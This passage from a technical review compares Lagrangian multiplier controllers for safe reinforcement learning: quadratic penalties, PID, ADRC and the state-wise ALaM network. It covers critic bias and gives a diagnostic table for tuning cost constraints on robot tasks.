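where $\hat J_c$ is the upper confidence bound on cost and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda = 0.5$, $c = 0.02$ and the estimate is 30 on the scale of hazard steps, the weight is 0.6. If the estimate falls to 20, the weight is 0.4 at once, before $\lambda$ has had time to change.

The quadratic penalty has the same effect as a proportional term with $K_P = c$. Stooke and colleagues treat the penalty's extra curvature term as a drawback, but the same term appears in their own equations when $\lambda$ is written as the sum of its integral and proportional parts. The two methods can still differ in practice because a PID controller holds $\lambda$ fixed between measurements, while a penalty inside the policy's loss changes whenever the cost estimate does.

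The earlier choice between driving through the hazard (reward 10, cost 6) and going around it (reward 8, cost 2) shows why the penalty steadies learning near the budget. Suppose the budget is 4 per trip, so the best policy drives through half the time. At $\lambda = 0.5$ every mixture of the two routes has the same score, so nothing holds the policy at one half. With $\lambda$ slightly higher the robot should always go around, and with $\lambda$ slightly lower it should always drive through. The quadratic penalty gives the objective a single peak at

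$$J_c = d + \frac{0.5 - \lambda}{c},$$

as long as this lies between 2 and 6. With $c = 0.1$, a multiplier of 0.6 gives a cost of 3 and a multiplier of 0.4 gives a cost of 5, where the ordinary objective would jump to 2 and 6. Errors in $\lambda$ now have limited effects, and the policy no longer has a reason to switch abruptly.

In Wu and colleagues' ablations, removing the penalty increased the oscillations, and removing the upward margin in the cost estimate increased the violations. Both results would be expected if the penalty damps the oscillations and the margin offsets an underestimate of the cost.

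### Active disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything missing from the controller's model of the system as one disturbance, estimates it from measurements and cancels it. For a constrained agent, the disturbance includes the policy's drift towards higher reward and the noise in the costs.

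The controller also replaces the fixed budget with a target $r(t)$ that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to $d$. If the cost begins at 65 and is not changing, the target is

$$r(t) = 25 + 40\,(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}.$$

With $c_r = 0.1$, the target falls to 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. This allows some violations for a while to avoid a sharp reaction at the start of training. For a robot that begins with no cost, the target instead rises from zero, so the early budget is below 25.

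After the disturbance estimate has been substituted into the control rule, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)(J_c - r) + (k_d + \omega)\frac{d(J_c - r)}{dt} + \omega k_p\int (J_c - r)\,dt - \frac{d^2r}{dt^2}.$$

Here $k_p$ and $k_d$ are gains, and $\omega$ sets how fast the disturbance estimate adapts. Zhang and colleagues present PID as a special case of this rule, but once the target has reached the budget, the rule is itself a PID controller. With $k_p = k_d = 0.1$ and $\omega = 1$, its proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.2, 0.1 and 1.1. ADRC adds the moving target and a way to choose the gains. The theorem on its faster response compares it only with integral control, so it does not establish an advantage over a well-tuned PID controller.

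On two driving and pushing tasks, ADRC had the lowest average cost during training with all four base algorithms:

| Base algorithm | Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CarPush | 43.4 | 33.7 | 29.2 |
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 54.2 | 49.0 | 30.1 |
| TRPO | CarPush | 31.0 | 25.8 | 20.5 |
| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 43.7 | 30.9 | 22.0 |
| DDPG | CarPush | 35.0 | 28.4 | 21.6 |
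| DDPG | RacecarGoal | 40.8 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| TD3 | CarPush | 43.4 | 38.9 | 20.7 |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 42.6 | 41.6 | 39.7 |

The gains on RacecarGoal were negligible for DDPG and TD3, the two off-policy algorithms. For PPO on the same task, ADRC reduced the average cost by 39 percent compared with PID, although the standard deviations were 13 and 19.

The abstract reports larger reductions, of up to 74 percent in the violation rate, 89 percent in the size of violations and 67 percent in average cost. These figures match the results for the best of three $k_p$ settings, compared with a single PID setting, in a sensitivity test on RacecarGoal. The test does not list returns, so it does not show how much reward was lost at the safest setting.

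In an ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal, the average cost was 21.2 for the full method, 36.4 without the moving target and 46.4 for the PID baseline. Without the moving target, the method is a PID controller with automatically chosen gains. Its cost was 10 points lower than the baseline's, which suggests that better gains would have lowered the baseline's cost too.

Noisy costs can distort the automatic choice of $\omega$, which depends on the largest ratio so far between a change in the cost's acceleration and a change in the cost itself. If each cost average has a standard error of 8, noise alone gives the numerator a standard deviation of about 36. Two successive averages that differ by only 0.1 would then produce a ratio in the hundreds, and the running maximum never decreases. An implementer should log $\omega$ and check whether the code limits it. The printed equations have the multiplier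 push cost upwards, but the final rule above is correct for a multiplier that pushes it down.

### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier limits the cost of whole episodes, but some designers want the constraint to hold from every state, which requires a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network $\lambda(s)$ to supply these multipliers. The method, ALaM, requires the discounted future cost from each state to be at most 0.1. This limit is strict, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a state violates it if it leads with certainty to a hazard step within the next 229 steps.

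Earlier multiplier networks moved their weights in proportion to the violation in each sampled state, and training oscillated badly. Zhang and colleagues explain that a change meant for one state also alters $\lambda$ in its neighbours, and that the size of the change depends on the network's own gradients. ALaM computes a target for each state and trains the network to match it:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho\,(\hat V_c(s) - 0.1)\big).$$

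If $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\rho = 1$, a state with a predicted cost of 0.5 gets a target of 0.6, and one with a predicted cost of zero gets 0.1. The policy's objective also includes a quadratic penalty of strength $\rho$, as in CAL. The algorithm multiplies $\rho$ by 1.01 when violations are too large and caps it at 5.

ALaM was combined with Soft Actor-Critic and tested on eight tasks with five seeds and 4 million steps each. Averaged over the tasks, it had the best combination of return and cost among eight methods. A PID version of the same algorithm reduced the oscillations of the ordinary multiplier but often lowered return. Replacing the target with the older kind of update made ALaM oscillate more and perform worse.

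ALaM takes five gradient steps for each multiplier update. The printed loss doesn't show whether the target stays fixed during these steps, but a reimplementation should keep it fixed. If the code recomputes the target from the current network at every step, the gradient is the same as in the older update, apart from a constant and the floor at zero.

The convergence proof assumes exact function approximation, a return that is concave in the policy, and a cost that is convex in the policy. Neural-network policies do not generally satisfy these conditions.

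ALaM depends more on its cost critics than does a method that updates a single multiplier from measured costs. In the narrow gap where the robot has never got stuck, a critic that predicts zero cost lowers the multiplier for that state. The paper's claim that the learned multipliers are well calibrated rests on heatmaps, in which high values surround the obstacles and spread further as the robot moves faster. This pattern is plausible, but testing calibration would require a comparison with realized costs from those states.

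### A smoother path to the wrong cost

If the multiplier follows a critic that underestimates cost by 10 hazard steps, the robot's cost ends up around 35, as before. With an ordinary multiplier, the cost might swing between 20 and 50, which would put it within the budget for about 27 percent of the updates. A well-tuned PID controller removes the swings and holds the cost at 35, so it is never within the budget, although the logged multiplier and predicted cost look much better than with the ordinary multiplier.

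None of the other changes helps with this error. The quadratic penalty pulls the policy towards a predicted cost of 25, more strongly when $c$ is larger. ADRC's integral term removes any lasting difference between the measured cost and the target, but it cannot detect an error in the measurement. ALaM applies the same kind of correction in each state, so underestimating the cost in a state loosens the constraint in that state.

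A critic that merely lags also changes which gains are safe. If the critic closes a fraction $\eta$ of its gap per update, the proportional term stops the swings from growing only when

$$K_P > \frac{K_I}{\eta}.$$

With $K_I = 0.002$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the threshold is 0.1. A gain of 0.02, which nearly eliminated each swing when the update used realized costs, would now let swings grow almost sixfold per cycle. In principle, a derivative term could undo the lag, because the realized cost in this model equals the prediction plus the prediction's latest change divided by $\eta$. But dividing by $\eta = 0.02$ multiplies every change in the prediction, including noise, by 50.

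A PID controller that updates the multiplier from realized costs can bring the true average cost to the budget even if the critic's estimates are too high or too low overall. But if the critic ranks two actions' costs in the wrong order, a faster controller only pushes the policy towards the higher-cost action sooner.

### When to change the controller and when to repair the critic

Existing logs often contain enough data to tell whether the cost signal is miscalibrated. Over one full swing, the multiplier returns to its starting value, so the increases and decreases from an ordinary update must cancel, which means the cost signal driving the update averaged exactly the budget. If the budget is 25 and the realized cost averaged 33 over the same updates, the signal was too low by 8 on average.

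Error from lag mostly cancels over a full cycle, so this comparison isolates the lasting bias. It is also fairly precise, because a cycle of 63 updates with 25 new episodes each contains 1,575 episodes, and with a standard deviation of 40 their mean has a standard error of 1.0. The calculation fails if $\lambda$ reaches zero or a cap during the cycle, or if the algorithm uses Adam or a weighted-average integral. In those cases, the tester needs the rollout check on a frozen checkpoint.

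| Realized cost | If λ follows realized cost | If λ follows the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Swings, with an average near the budget | Change the controller | Change the controller, and make the critic faster if it lags |
| Swings, with an average above the budget | Check for a floor, a cap or old episodes | Repair the critic or switch to realized cost |
| Steady above the budget, with λ flat | Check for a cap or a leaking integral | Repair the critic or switch to realized cost |
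| Steady above the budget, with λ climbing | Test the critic's ranking of actions | Test the critic's ranking of actions |

When the table indicates that the controller is the problem, adding a proportional term is a good first step because it has the best experimental support and needs only one new setting. The engineer should start with a small $K_P$, increase it until the swings stop, and then confirm on several seeds that returns have not fallen.

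When both the critic and the multiplier update need work, it is better to fix the critic first, because fixing it changes how strongly the policy reacts to $\lambda$. If the old critic captured 60 percent of each cost difference and the new one captures all of it, $\kappa$ in the example rises from 3 to 5, and the engineer has to check the gains again.
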